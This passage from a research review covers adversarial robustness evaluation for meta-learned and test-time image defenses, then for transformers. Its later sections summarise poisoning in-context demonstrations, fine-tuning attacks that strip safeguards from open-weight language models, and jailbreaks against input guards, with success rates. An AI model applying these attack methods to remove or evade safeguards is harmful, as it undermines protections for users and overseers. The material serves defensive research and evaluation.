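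A simpler way to cover several norms is to take a network already robust in one norm and continue adversarial training with others for a few epochs, as in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021). One epoch gave an ImageNet network significant robustness in a new norm. On handwritten digits, five epochs of fine-tuning gave 57.5% worst-case accuracy, compared with 48.7% for MSD. The learned noise generator took 30 epochs from random weights and did not beat MSD's worst case on CIFAR-10. A developer who can download a robust network therefore has little reason to train the generator.

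MAT has the strongest case of the group because the top RobustBench models address a different threat. A network that resists every individual perturbation within a budget also resists any universal one within it, but those models train for 8/255, well below the 20/255 in MAT's test. The 8/255 limit also excludes patches, which can change a pixel completely. Testing whether MAT still has an advantage would require running ordinary adversarial training with well-tuned patch attacks that start from photographs, then comparing the two methods at equal computation.

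## Do the reported gains survive stronger and adaptive attacks?

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy, because a better attack may find a perturbation that works on an image where earlier attacks failed. Further testing can lower the score but not raise it. How far to trust a score depends on how hard the model's developers tried to break it.

### How hard the meta-learning papers tested

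ADML had the weakest test of the few-shot defenses. Its 5-shot score on MiniImagenet fell from 57.0% under the FGSM attack of Yin and colleagues to 18.5% when Goldblum and colleagues retested it with PGD. The stronger attack doesn't explain the whole drop, because the retest also used a new implementation, which was twelve points less accurate on clean images, and probably a larger attack budget. Yin and colleagues list their main budget as 2 without stating the scale. If they meant pixel values from 0 to 255, the retest allowed changes four times as large.

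The original results already gave reason to doubt ADML's robustness. Yin and colleagues attacked it with FGSM at budgets of 0.2 and 2, and in seven of ten comparisons it was more accurate at the larger budget. On 5-shot CIFAR-100 tasks with clean support images, it scored 59.2% at the smaller budget and 65.7% at the larger. An attacker who may change a pixel by 2 may also change it by 0.2, so true robust accuracy at the larger budget can't be higher than 59.2%. FGSM missed the smaller perturbations because it always takes the full step. ADML was trained on FGSM images with a budget of 2, so it had probably learned to handle those particular images, much as Mądry and colleagues' network did when they trained it on FGSM. Yin and colleagues took the steady accuracy across budgets as evidence of robustness.

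Goldblum and colleagues tested adversarial querying much more thoroughly. On 5-shot MiniImagenet tasks, the R2-D2 version's accuracy fell by only about one percentage point when they restarted PGD from 20 random points, and it didn't fall under MI-FGSM, which repeats FGSM with momentum. On CIFAR-FS, the network scored 44.8% under PGD with one start and 46.6% with twenty. Extra restarts can't raise accuracy, and the difference is far too large to be sampling error, so the two scores probably come from different networks or settings.

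The few-shot gains shrank under AutoAttack but did not disappear. Goldblum and colleagues report no AutoAttack results, but Dong and colleagues later ran the attack and found that adversarial querying scored five points lower than under PGD, and R-MAML almost ten points lower. These drops are larger than usual. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, ran PGD and AutoAttack on twelve adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. AutoAttack gave a lower score every time, by 1.1 to 3.5 points on eleven networks and by 8.0 on the other. These drops were smaller partly because their PGD was stronger, with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

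RESISTANCE and LAS-AT also have AutoAttack results. For the other methods, the table lists the hardest test their developers ran and the most important test still missing.

| Method | Hardest test | Missing test |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-AT | Stored images that fooled another network | Any attack on the adapted weights |
| Meta-learned radio classifiers | Perturbations made on substitute networks | Substitutes that copy the meta-learned defense |
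| MetaAdvDet | Joint attack on the classifier and the detector | An attack on the detector after fine-tuning |
| MID | AutoAttack, probably aimed at the teacher network | A confirmed attack on MID's own weights |
| Learned attacker (Jiang and colleagues) | 100-step PGD and C&W | AutoAttack |
| Learned noise | AutoAttack in two norms | A strong ℓ1 attack |
| CAAT | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
| MAT | Universal attacks tuned for each model | Printed patches |

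Anyone with the weights of MID, CAAT or the networks trained with a learned attacker could run the missing test with existing software. To test the methods in the first three rows, they would also have to reproduce the adaptation, because the weights being attacked depend on the examples the model adapted to.

### Why adaptation makes attacks fail

A few-shot classifier finishes adapting before it receives the test images, so by then it is an ordinary network and AutoAttack works on it as usual. The main risk is attacking the wrong weights, for example by using adversarial images generated before the model adapted.

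The problem is harder when a defense runs an optimisation for every input, because an exact gradient has to pass back through all of its steps. Each step multiplies the gradient by some factor, so after many steps the gradient can become so small or so large that it gives the attacker little useful information. Over forty steps, a factor of 0.5 shrinks the gradient to about a trillionth of its size, and a factor of 1.5 enlarges it about eleven million times.

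Such defenses are also slow. An attack that takes an hour on an ordinary network takes three weeks on a defense that needs 518 times as long per image. This tempts evaluators to use fewer steps and restarts, which makes the defense look stronger.

Evaluators have three main tools for these problems. The simplest is a transfer attack, which uses perturbations made for another network, usually the defense's own classifier without the test-time optimisation. This avoids the difficult gradients.

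Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) replaces a useless gradient with an approximate one. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. With BPDA, the attacker runs the real defense on the forward pass but computes the gradient as if the rounding did nothing. If the loss rises by 2 for each unit of the rounded value, the attacker uses a gradient of 2 instead of 0. The same approximation works for a defense that cleans up an image, since the cleaned image usually looks much like the original, but it becomes less accurate as the number of cleaning steps grows.

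Expectation over transformation, or EoT, deals with randomness. If a defense adds random noise to its input, the gradient from a single run points partly in a random direction. The attacker runs the defense K times on the same image and averages:

g = (1/K) Σₖ ∇ₓ L(f(x, rₖ), y)

Here rₖ is the noise in run k, and f(x, rₖ) is the defense's output with that noise. The random part of the average shrinks by a factor of √K, so 16 runs reduce it to a quarter and 200 runs to about a fourteenth. The attack takes K times as much computation.

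### Nine test-time defenses

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, used these tools to retest nine published defenses on CIFAR-10. Seven use purification, which alters the input to remove the attack before classifying it. The other two, SODEF and closed-loop control, run an iterative computation inside the network. The perturbation budget was 2/255 for closed-loop control and 8/255 for the rest.

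| Defense | Reported | Retested | Static network alone | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLD+ (trained with a discriminator, which also guides purification) | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| SOAP (self-supervised purification) | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| ADP (purification with a generative model) | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Closed-loop control | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Anti-adversaries | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
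| AID-purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| SODEF (a layer that solves a differential equation) | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Contrastive purification | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| HD (perturbs the input against every class) | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |

The "reported" score for closed-loop control is Croce and colleagues' own reproduction of the original test. Its developers had claimed 50%.

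Every score fell by between 5 and 52 points, with a median drop of 12.6. The last five defenses in the table start from an adversarially trained network. None made it more robust, and four made it less robust, by 1.0 to 5.5 points. The first four defenses start from networks with little or no robustness. Of these, only ADP gained much, and its score of 33.7% is still about ten points below that of the original network of Mądry and colleagues, which needs no extra computation at test time.

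SOAP cleans an image by adjusting it until the classifier gives similar outputs for two altered versions of it, trying eleven adjustment sizes with five steps each. Its original test failed because it relied on FGSM images made for the static network, without this cleaning process. Croce and colleagues instead steered the whole process towards a wrong answer by averaging the gradients over the intermediate and final images. They ran this attack for 1,000 steps, or about 111,000 forward passes per image.

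ADP only runs an image through networks that have ordinary gradients, so an attacker can compute the exact gradient. ADP's developers had instead tested it with BPDA, which approximates the gradient, and EoT. Croce and colleagues used the exact gradient in an attack with just ten steps, averaging 200 gradients at each, and measured half the reported accuracy.

The anti-adversary defense adds a helpful perturbation to test images, as CAAT does to training images. It changes each image to make the classifier more confident in its current answer. This can't correct a wrong answer, but it flattens the loss around each image, which leaves PGD little gradient to follow. Croce and colleagues therefore used RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, and it reduced accuracy to 66.6% with or without the defense. Adversarial images transferred from the static network lowered both accuracies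 to 63.7%, so the entire reported gain came from gradient masking.

Two of the inflated scores came partly from a software default. When AutoAttack fails to fool a network, it returns the original image. This is harmless when testing that network but misleading in a transfer attack, which uses the returned images to test a different model. AutoAttack fails on more than half of the images for the robust network inside SODEF, so most of the "adversarial" images used to test SODEF were clean. SODEF scored 60.9% on this set. When Croce and colleagues instead transferred the perturbations with the highest loss, whether or not they had fooled the robust network, SODEF scored 52.2%. The same correction lowered contrastive purification's score from 67.0% to 63.9%, before they attacked that defense directly.

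A larger version of SODEF is the RobustBench entry mentioned earlier that fell to 64.20%. The network inside it scores 66.56% without SODEF.

In one more favourable result, AID-purifier raised robust accuracy on SVHN from 10.5% to 29.1% at a budget of 12/255, and accuracy was still 25.0% under a longer attack. But the static network was unusually weak, and Croce and colleagues got more than 40% with standard adversarial training. They also had to test contrastive purification on batches of 50 images instead of 512, which may have reduced its robustness. They still consider test-time defenses a promising idea.

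Croce and colleagues describe none of the nine defenses as meta-learned, so their results apply to meta-learning only by analogy. They say little about adversarial querying and R-MAML, whose weights are fixed by the time the test images arrive. The results are more relevant to Meta-AT and the radio classifiers, which also rely on updates during use and which nobody attacked directly in the original tests. Their reported scores could be inflated for the same reasons, but we can't predict by how much from the drops in the table.

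### Defenses that learn from the test images

A closer comparison comes from defenses that update their weights using the attacked images themselves. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, describe the contest as a game. The attacker perturbs a batch of test images, the defender learns a new model after receiving it, and a referee measures that model's accuracy on the same batch. The attacker knows the learning method and the starting weights, but not the random numbers the defender will use. If U′ is the perturbed batch and Γ(U′) the model the defender learns from it, the attacker wants

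max over U′ of L(Γ(U′), U′)

The batch appears twice because it both shapes the model and has to fool it. Repeatedly attacking the current model and letting the defender learn from the result can cycle. If perturbation A fools every model except one that has just learned from A, and the same is true of B, the attacker will alternate between A and B, and the defender will resist each one when it arrives.

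Chen and colleagues' solution is to attack many models at once:

1. Craft a perturbed batch against the starting model.
2. Run the defender's learning method on that batch to get a new model.
3. Craft another batch that raises the average loss over all the models so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the batch that did most damage to the model that learned from it.

A perturbation that works on several versions of the model will probably work on the next one too. In another variant, step 3 raises the lowest of the losses instead of the average. Chen and colleagues call the method the greedy model space attack (GMSA). The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The "transferred" column uses AutoAttack images made for a static network, and the last column gives the lowest accuracy under any attack they tried.

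| Defense | Starting network | Static network | Transferred | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMC | Ordinary training | 0.0% | 94.2% | 8.0% |
| RMC | Adversarial training | 44.3% | 77.9% | 39.6% |
| DENT | Adversarial training, extra data | 58.0% | 64.4% | 59.3% |
| DANN | Ordinary training | 0.0% | 66.6% | 5.5% |
| Retraining with fresh randomness | Adversarial training | 45.3% | 72.1% | 54.1% |

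RMC is the closest of these methods to Meta-AT because it uses the same sort of fine-tuning, though its starting weights weren't meta-trained. For each test image, it looks up 1,024 similar images in a store of clean and attacked training images and fine-tunes the network on them with their labels. Its accuracy was higher under the transferred attack (94.2%) than on clean images (93.1%), which should have aroused suspicion. Even the simple back-and-forth attack reduced its accuracy to 8.5%. When RMC started from an adversarially trained network, its accuracy under attack was almost five points lower than that network's alone.

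DENT adjusts the scaling parameters of a network's normalisation layers to make its predictions more confident. Its developers reported gains of more than 20 points, and the network in the table scored 78.8% when AutoAttack ran directly on DENT. Chen and colleagues made adversarial examples that the static network misclassified with high confidence, which made the mistakes harder for DENT to correct. Across seven starting networks, DENT's lowest scores then ranged from 0.6 points below the static network's to 2.4 points above.

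The attacker could also choose the order of the images. DENT's objective encourages the predictions in each batch to be spread evenly over the classes. The attacker collected up to 256 images and sorted them by label, so that each batch of 128 covered only about half of the ten classes. DENT probably pushed some images towards classes that weren't in the batch. All seven networks became less robust with DENT than without it, by 2.5 to 7.7 points. An attacker who sends many images to a shared service could arrange them this way.

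DANN trains a network to produce features from which it is hard to tell whether an input came from the training data or the new batch. Owfi and colleagues used the same approach for their radio classifiers. On photographs, this defense kept 54.0% accuracy under the back-and-forth attack but only 5.5% under GMSA. The radio version may be more robust because it started from meta-learned weights and had a few labelled signals. However, its developers tested it only with transferred perturbations, and DANN also did well against those.

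Chen and colleagues also tested URejectron, a defense that refuses to classify inputs that look unlike its training data. On traffic signs, it rejected images attacked with PGD but accepted those attacked with C&W. It also rejected every image in a slightly brightened set, although the classifier labeled 98.9% of them correctly.

The positive finding is in the last row of the results table. After each batch arrives, the defender trains a new network from scratch with ordinary adversarial training and new random numbers. The attacker can't know the resulting weights, so Chen and colleagues crafted adversarial images against ten networks trained in the same way and tested them on an eleventh. Robust accuracy was 54.1%, almost nine points higher than the static network's. On handwritten digits, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, it rose from 86.6% to 94.3%.

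This comparison favours the retrained network, because the attacker had the exact weights of the static one. A developer might get much the same benefit by training one network and keeping its weights secret, at least until an attacker learned enough about it from its outputs. Retraining is hardly practical, since each batch of test images requires a full run of 110 epochs with ten-step PGD. Meta-learning could allow frequent updates with much less computation. But networks trained for only a few steps from the same public weights are likely to resemble one another, so an attack on one would probably work on the rest.

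### Can a meta-learned attack do better?

Meta-learning can also help evaluators. Model-agnostic meta-attack (MAMA), the method of Yang and colleagues, replaces PGD's fixed update rule with a small recurrent network, much like the one Xiong and Hsieh used in adversarial training. MAMA differs in that it has to work on defenses it has never met, so its training holds some back:

max over φ of J(φ; F₁) + μ J(φ + β∇J(φ; F₁); F₂)

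φ stands for the weights of the attack network, and J measures the loss it causes over all the steps of an attack. F₁ is a set of three defenses and F₂ is a fourth, chosen afresh each time. The second term rewards an update that improves the attack on F₁ and also helps against F₂. The constant μ balances the two terms, and β is the size of the trial step. This is the same structure as MID's objective, with attacks and defenses exchanged. J also includes a penalty for straying far from PGD's own choice of direction, which made training faster and the final attack stronger.

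Yang and colleagues combined the learned rule with ODI, an existing method for choosing varied starting points. On the twelve CIFAR-10 networks, the combination always beat AutoAttack, but only by 0.03 to 0.40 points. Adding the rule to ODI lowered accuracy by just 0.05 to 0.18 points. Holding back a defense during training contributed less still, lowering accuracy on four unfamiliar defenses by 0.04 to 0.07 points compared with training on all the available defenses together.

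MAMA's practical advantage is speed, since it needs about 2,000 forward passes per image, compared with 7,400 for AutoAttack. Yang and colleagues also used the attack on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet without retraining it, and it matched AutoAttack or beat it by up to 0.05 points.

These small margins suggest that AutoAttack is close to the limit of what gradient attacks can achieve against adversarially trained networks. The original papers on those networks had overstated robustness too, by a median of about three points and in one case by more than eight. For the nine test-time defenses, the median overstatement was almost thirteen points. Yang and colleagues trained and tested MAMA only on networks with fixed weights, so its results don't show how it would perform against a defense that optimises during use.

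### What a credible test needs

Croce and colleagues give a checklist for test-time defenses, and most of it applies to meta-learned ones. Chen and colleagues' game adds the questions of order and secrecy. Together with the weaknesses in the meta-learning papers, they suggest the following steps:

1. State who moves last. The threat model should say whether the attacker sees the adapted weights, knows the random numbers, can alter the examples the model adapts to, or can choose the order of the test images.
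2. Attack the weights in use. If adaptation ends before the test image arrives, run AutoAttack on the adapted model. Meta-AT needs this test most.
3. Let the attacker respond. After the model adapts to one attack, craft a new one against the result. If random choices make the exact weights unpredictable, attack several likely versions together, as in GMSA.
4. Transfer attacks from the static network and from other robust networks. Keep the perturbation with the highest loss for each image, even if it didn't fool the network it was made for.
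5. Run attacks that need no gradients. Square uses the model's output scores and RayS only its predicted labels, so a defense that merely hides its gradients will do worse against them than against PGD.
6. If the defense optimises for each input, compute exact gradients where possible. Otherwise, try several approximations with BPDA. Average over random draws with EoT, or fix the random numbers.
7. Look for impossible results. Accuracy should not rise with the budget, as ADML's did, or be higher on attacked images than on clean ones, as with RMC and MID. A single attack step should not do more damage than many, and an attack designed for the defense should be at least as strong as a general one.
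8. Test the same model without adaptation, and an adversarially trained model with the same adaptation. Without these controls, a high score might come from better starting weights or from the extra examples.
9. Report the computation needed for each prediction and each update. A defense that takes 400 times as long as its static network should be compared with a much larger static network.

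## Does the idea carry over to transformers and large language models?

Large language models can adapt to a task without updating their weights. If a prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new case, the model can often solve the new case in the same way. Researchers call this in-context learning. It works in transformers, the architecture behind these models, because a transformer processes the whole prompt together and can use the examples when it computes its answer.

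In-context learning is a form of meta-learning. The solved examples, or demonstrations, are the support set, and the new case is the query. Training over many tasks corresponds to MAML's outer loop, and the inner loop happens inside a single forward pass. Because the model takes no gradient steps at test time, an evaluator can attack it like any network with fixed weights.

### Robust features in a one-layer transformer

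In *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025) asked whether a transformer adversarially trained on many tasks would resist attacks on a new task, given only clean demonstrations. The attacker perturbs only the query, as in adversarial querying.

To make the mathematics tractable, they used a transformer with one layer and no softmax (the non-linear step in normal attention):

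f(Z) = (1/N) P Z M Zᵀ Q Z

Each of the first N columns of Z holds the features and label (+1 or −1) of one demonstration. The last column holds the query, with a zero in place of the label. P and Q are the trainable weights, and M keeps the query out of the summary of the demonstrations. The bottom-right entry of f(Z) is the score, and its sign is the predicted label.

The theory divides features into robust and non-robust ones. Robust features, such as an object's shape, are strongly linked to the label. Non-robust features, such as a faint texture, have a weak but real link that a perturbation too small to notice can reverse. Each training task has one robust feature among many non-robust ones, and the position of the robust feature changes from task to task. No single linear classifier can be robust on every task, so the transformer has to infer from the demonstrations which feature is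 robust.

Kumano and colleagues derived the best weights exactly for certain budgets. With ordinary training, the score is proportional to the plain sum of the query's features. With adversarial training, at a budget just large enough to defeat an ordinary linear classifier, the score gives feature i the weight

wᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ (sₙ + yₙ) xₙᵢ

where xₙᵢ is feature i of demonstration n, yₙ is that demonstration's label, and sₙ is the sum of its features. Features that are large in the demonstrations therefore get large weights.

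Suppose the correct label is +1, the robust feature is 1, and each of twenty non-robust features is 0.1. The plain sum is 3. An attacker who may change every feature by 0.2 lowers it by 21 × 0.2 = 4.2, to −1.2, which makes the prediction wrong. If the demonstrations have the same pattern, the second rule weights the robust feature and each non-robust feature in the ratio 1 to 0.1. With weights of 1 and 0.1, the clean score is 1 + 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.2. The same attack lowers it by 0.2 × (1 + 20 × 0.1) = 0.6, to 0.6, so the prediction stays correct.

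If robust features have size α and non-robust ones size β, an attack of about size β defeats the ordinary model once there are roughly α/β non-robust features for each robust one. For the adversarially trained model, this threshold is about (α/β)². With α = 160/255 and β = 8/255, the thresholds are 20 and 400, ignoring constant factors.

The result depends on features being either large or small, whereas real data have features of every size in between. It also concerns the average score under attack, which does not determine accuracy. When there are extremely many non-robust features, an attack budget close to their size makes the best weights all zero, so the transformer gives no answer. A simple rule that relies on the largest feature would still work on the training tasks, so this failure comes from the one-layer model.

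Kumano and colleagues also identify two drawbacks of robust models. On the occasional input where the robust feature is misleading, an ordinary model can still get the right answer from the non-robust features, but the robust model largely ignores those features and gets the answer wrong. The robust model also needs more demonstrations to reach the same clean accuracy as an ordinary model.

### Deeper transformers and real images

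In a follow-up, Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, allowed several layers and features of any size. Each task has two classes with bell-shaped distributions, and a new task is a random rotation of the same pair. Before rotation, if the features vary independently, the most robust classifier possible gives feature i the weight

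μᵢ / (σᵢ² + τ)

where μᵢ is the feature's average for the class labelled +1, σᵢ² is its variance, and τ grows with the perturbation budget. Take one feature with mean 1 and variance 1, and another with mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Without an attacker, τ is 0 and the weights are 1 and 10, so the classifier relies mainly on the small, steady feature. At τ = 1, which corresponds to a perturbation of length 0.51, the weights are 0.5 and 0.1, and the large feature matters more.

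After adversarial training on T tasks with N demonstrations each, a transformer with enough layers comes within about 1/√T + 1/N of the lowest possible error under attack, up to a constant factor. More demonstrations can't make up for too few training tasks, or the reverse. After ordinary training, the error under attack generally stays above that minimum, even with unlimited data.

However, ridge regression, which R2-D2 already fits to its support images, finds the same classifier if it has plenty of data and the right penalty, τ. In effect, the transformer learns which penalty to use through adversarial training. The same penalty suits every task here because the tasks are all rotations of one another, but real tasks may vary more.

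Both works include tests on real images. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack. Every task has two classes, so always giving the same answer would score 50%.

| Work | Images | Ordinary pretraining | Adversarial pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumano and colleagues | MNIST | 94% / 4% | 93% / 72% |
| Kumano and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 91% / 20% | 89% / 62% |
| Kumano and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 68% / 21% | 64% / 34% |
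| Kumano | Tiny ImageNet | 77.4% / 27.6% | 67.0% / 52.8% |
| Kumano | Caltech-256 | 78.0% / 23.8% | 74.6% / 62.4% |

The first three rows use the one-layer model and budgets of 0.1 or 0.15, well above 8/255. The last two use six-layer transformers with softmax attention and test them on classes absent from training. In these two rows, the attacker altered 512 summary features of each image instead of its pixels. Adversarial pretraining helped every time, but accuracy was below the 50% baseline on CIFAR-10 and barely above it on Tiny ImageNet.

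Neither work compares its transformer with robust transfer or with ridge regression on the same features. The experiments therefore show only that adversarial pretraining beats ordinary pretraining, which is a much easier test than those used for few-shot image classifiers.

### When the attacker changes the demonstrations

These results assume that the demonstrations are trustworthy. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who replaces some demonstrations to force a particular answer to a clean query. The model's task was linear regression, predicting a number from 20 features after 40 demonstrations.

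They proved that changing one demonstration can make a one-layer linear transformer output any number the attacker wants. Training leads this model to a rule equivalent to one step of gradient descent, so its prediction is proportional to the average of yᵢ(xᵢ · x), where x is the query. Suppose xᵢ · x is 2 for one of the 40 demonstrations. Raising that demonstration's label by 100 then raises the prediction by 100 × 2/40 = 5, ignoring the constant factor. The model has no way to detect and discard such an outlier. The robust one-layer transformer of Kumano and colleagues also averages over its demonstrations, so an extreme one could dominate its weights too.

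An eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer was also vulnerable. An attacker could move its output close to a chosen answer by altering the features of one demonstration, but usually had to alter several when changing only labels. Adding layers did not consistently protect the model. Longer prompts helped against a fixed number of altered demonstrations, but not against a fixed proportion.

Adversarial training worked better than Anwar and colleagues expected. Models trained with three altered demonstrations became much more resistant to attacks that altered seven, particularly when the attack changed features. Adding 100,000 steps of adversarial training to an ordinary model worked about as well as 500,000 steps from scratch. Training against altered features hardly reduced clean accuracy, while training against altered labels reduced it moderately. But the experiments covered one simple task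 with artificial data, and Anwar and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from them.

Researchers have begun to extend these ideas to transformers and large language models. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* trains a transformer together with a population of attackers that falsify the rewards it learns from. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses a simplified transformer to analyse training that perturbs a language model's embeddings, the vectors that represent pieces of text.

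### Safeguards that resist fine-tuning

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this with TAR (tampering attack resistance), a method that simulates the attacker's fine-tuning in its inner loop. They assume the attacker has full access to the weights but only enough computing power for perhaps 500 training steps. Someone with enough computing power to train a comparable model from scratch would not need to tamper with this one.

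TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and repeats these steps:

1. Copy the current weights θ and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how far the safeguard has failed in the copy.
3. Update the original weights θ to reduce that failure, with a second loss that preserves the model's general abilities.

The objective is

min over θ of λ₁ E [ L_TR(attack(θ), D_TR) ] + λ₂ L_retain(θ, D_retain)

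Here attack(θ) is the weights after the simulated fine-tuning, and E averages over a set of such attacks. L_TR is low when the safeguard still works on the restricted material D_TR after the attack. L_retain combines the usual language-modelling loss on harmless text with a penalty for changing the model's internal activations. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance.

TAR aims to find starting weights from which a few gradient steps achieve little, which is the opposite of MAML's aim. It also uses MAML's first-order approximation.

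Moving the starting weights farther from the attacker's goal may not be enough. In the earlier example with a single weight, each step halves the distance to the goal, so doubling that distance adds only one step to the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues met a similar problem when they used the negative of the attacker's loss as L_TR. The model learned to make the attacker's loss very high for the first few steps, but the loss then fell quickly. They got better results by rewarding high entropy, meaning that the attacked model spreads its predictions widely instead of favouring the right continuation. This eventually held the attacker back throughout the simulated fine-tuning.

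They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, with multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Guessing scores 25%, so a good safeguard keeps accuracy near that level. The table compares TAR with LLMU, the most robust earlier method, after up to 26 fine-tuning attacks. The last column gives accuracy on general-knowledge questions before any attack.

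| Subject | No safeguard | LLMU, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% / 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% / 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% / 60.7% |

TAR kept accuracy much closer to the level of random guessing than LLMU did, but lowered general knowledge scores by 10.6 points on average. The scores after attacks are also averages, so they can hide a successful attack. If 25 attacks on the biosecurity safeguard had left accuracy at 33.8% and one had restored it fully to 70.5%, the average would be 35.2%. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less reliable against some attacks that differed from those in training.

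TAR did less well at making a model keep refusing harmful requests. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a safeguard) succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3.

Outside researchers later found tamper-resistant safeguards much weaker than their developers had reported, and *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" in the field. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) continues the work on simulated attacks. Developers can also remove hazardous material from the training data, which needs no meta-learning. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) calls this filtering useful but "not unbreakable".

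### Rapid response without meta-learning

A company that runs a language model on its own servers can update its safeguards after an attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, a different group from the developers of MAD, tested how well this works when the company has seen only a few successful jailbreaks. Their best method updates an input guard, a separate model that screens prompts:

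1. Collect one or more successful jailbreaks that use a new strategy.
2. Have a language model write up to 1,000 variations that apply the same strategy to other harmful requests.
3. Fine-tune the guard on the original jailbreaks, the variations and harmless prompts.
4. Set the guard's threshold so that it refuses about as many harmless prompts as before.

They tried six jailbreak strategies on three language models. With one example of each strategy, the update cut the success rate of further attacks by 99.6%. It cut the success rate of modified versions, such as the same strategy with a different cipher, by 93.6%. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly.

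The generated variations account for much of this. After the same fine-tuning without them, the average success rate across the original and modified attacks was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. Using a more capable model to write the variations also helped, though less consistently. Meta-learning for new attacks is meant to make it possible to update a guard from one example, as was done here, but this guard started from ordinary training. Nobody has shown whether meta-learned starting weights would do better, and this benchmark leaves little room for improvement.

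The modified attacks were still related to the ones the guard had learned from. The benchmark also uses test prompts prepared in advance, so they aren't adapted to the updated guard. Peng and colleagues note that attackers who know how the system updates might design jailbreaks to exploit it. Rapid response also depends on noticing the first successful attacks, and it is a poor choice if a single harmful answer could do serious damage.

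### What changes in the threat model

Like the defenses for image classifiers, these defenses all learn from examples of attacks, and how well they work depends on how closely real attacks resemble those examples. But the attacker's options are often much harder to list than the perturbations of an image.

| Work | What the attacker changes | Limit on the attacker | Last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumano and colleagues, Kumano | The query | Size of the change | Attacker |
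| Anwar and colleagues | The demonstrations | Number of demonstrations altered | Model |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | The model's weights | Computing power | Attacker |
| Peng and colleagues | The wording of a prompt | None on wording | Defender, until the attack changes again |

For images, a budget of 8/255 defines a fixed set of perturbations that PGD can search fairly thoroughly. It also keeps the image recognisable, so the correct label normally stays the same. An attacker fine-tuning a language model with limited computing power can still choose the data, learning rate and training method, and 64-step simulations cover only a small part of those choices. A jailbreak need not resemble any harmless prompt, so there is no original to measure its distance from.

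Publishing the weights also lets an attacker keep a copy and try one attack after another in private, and the developer can't repair that copy. Rapid response is possible only while the developer controls the running system and can monitor how people use it.
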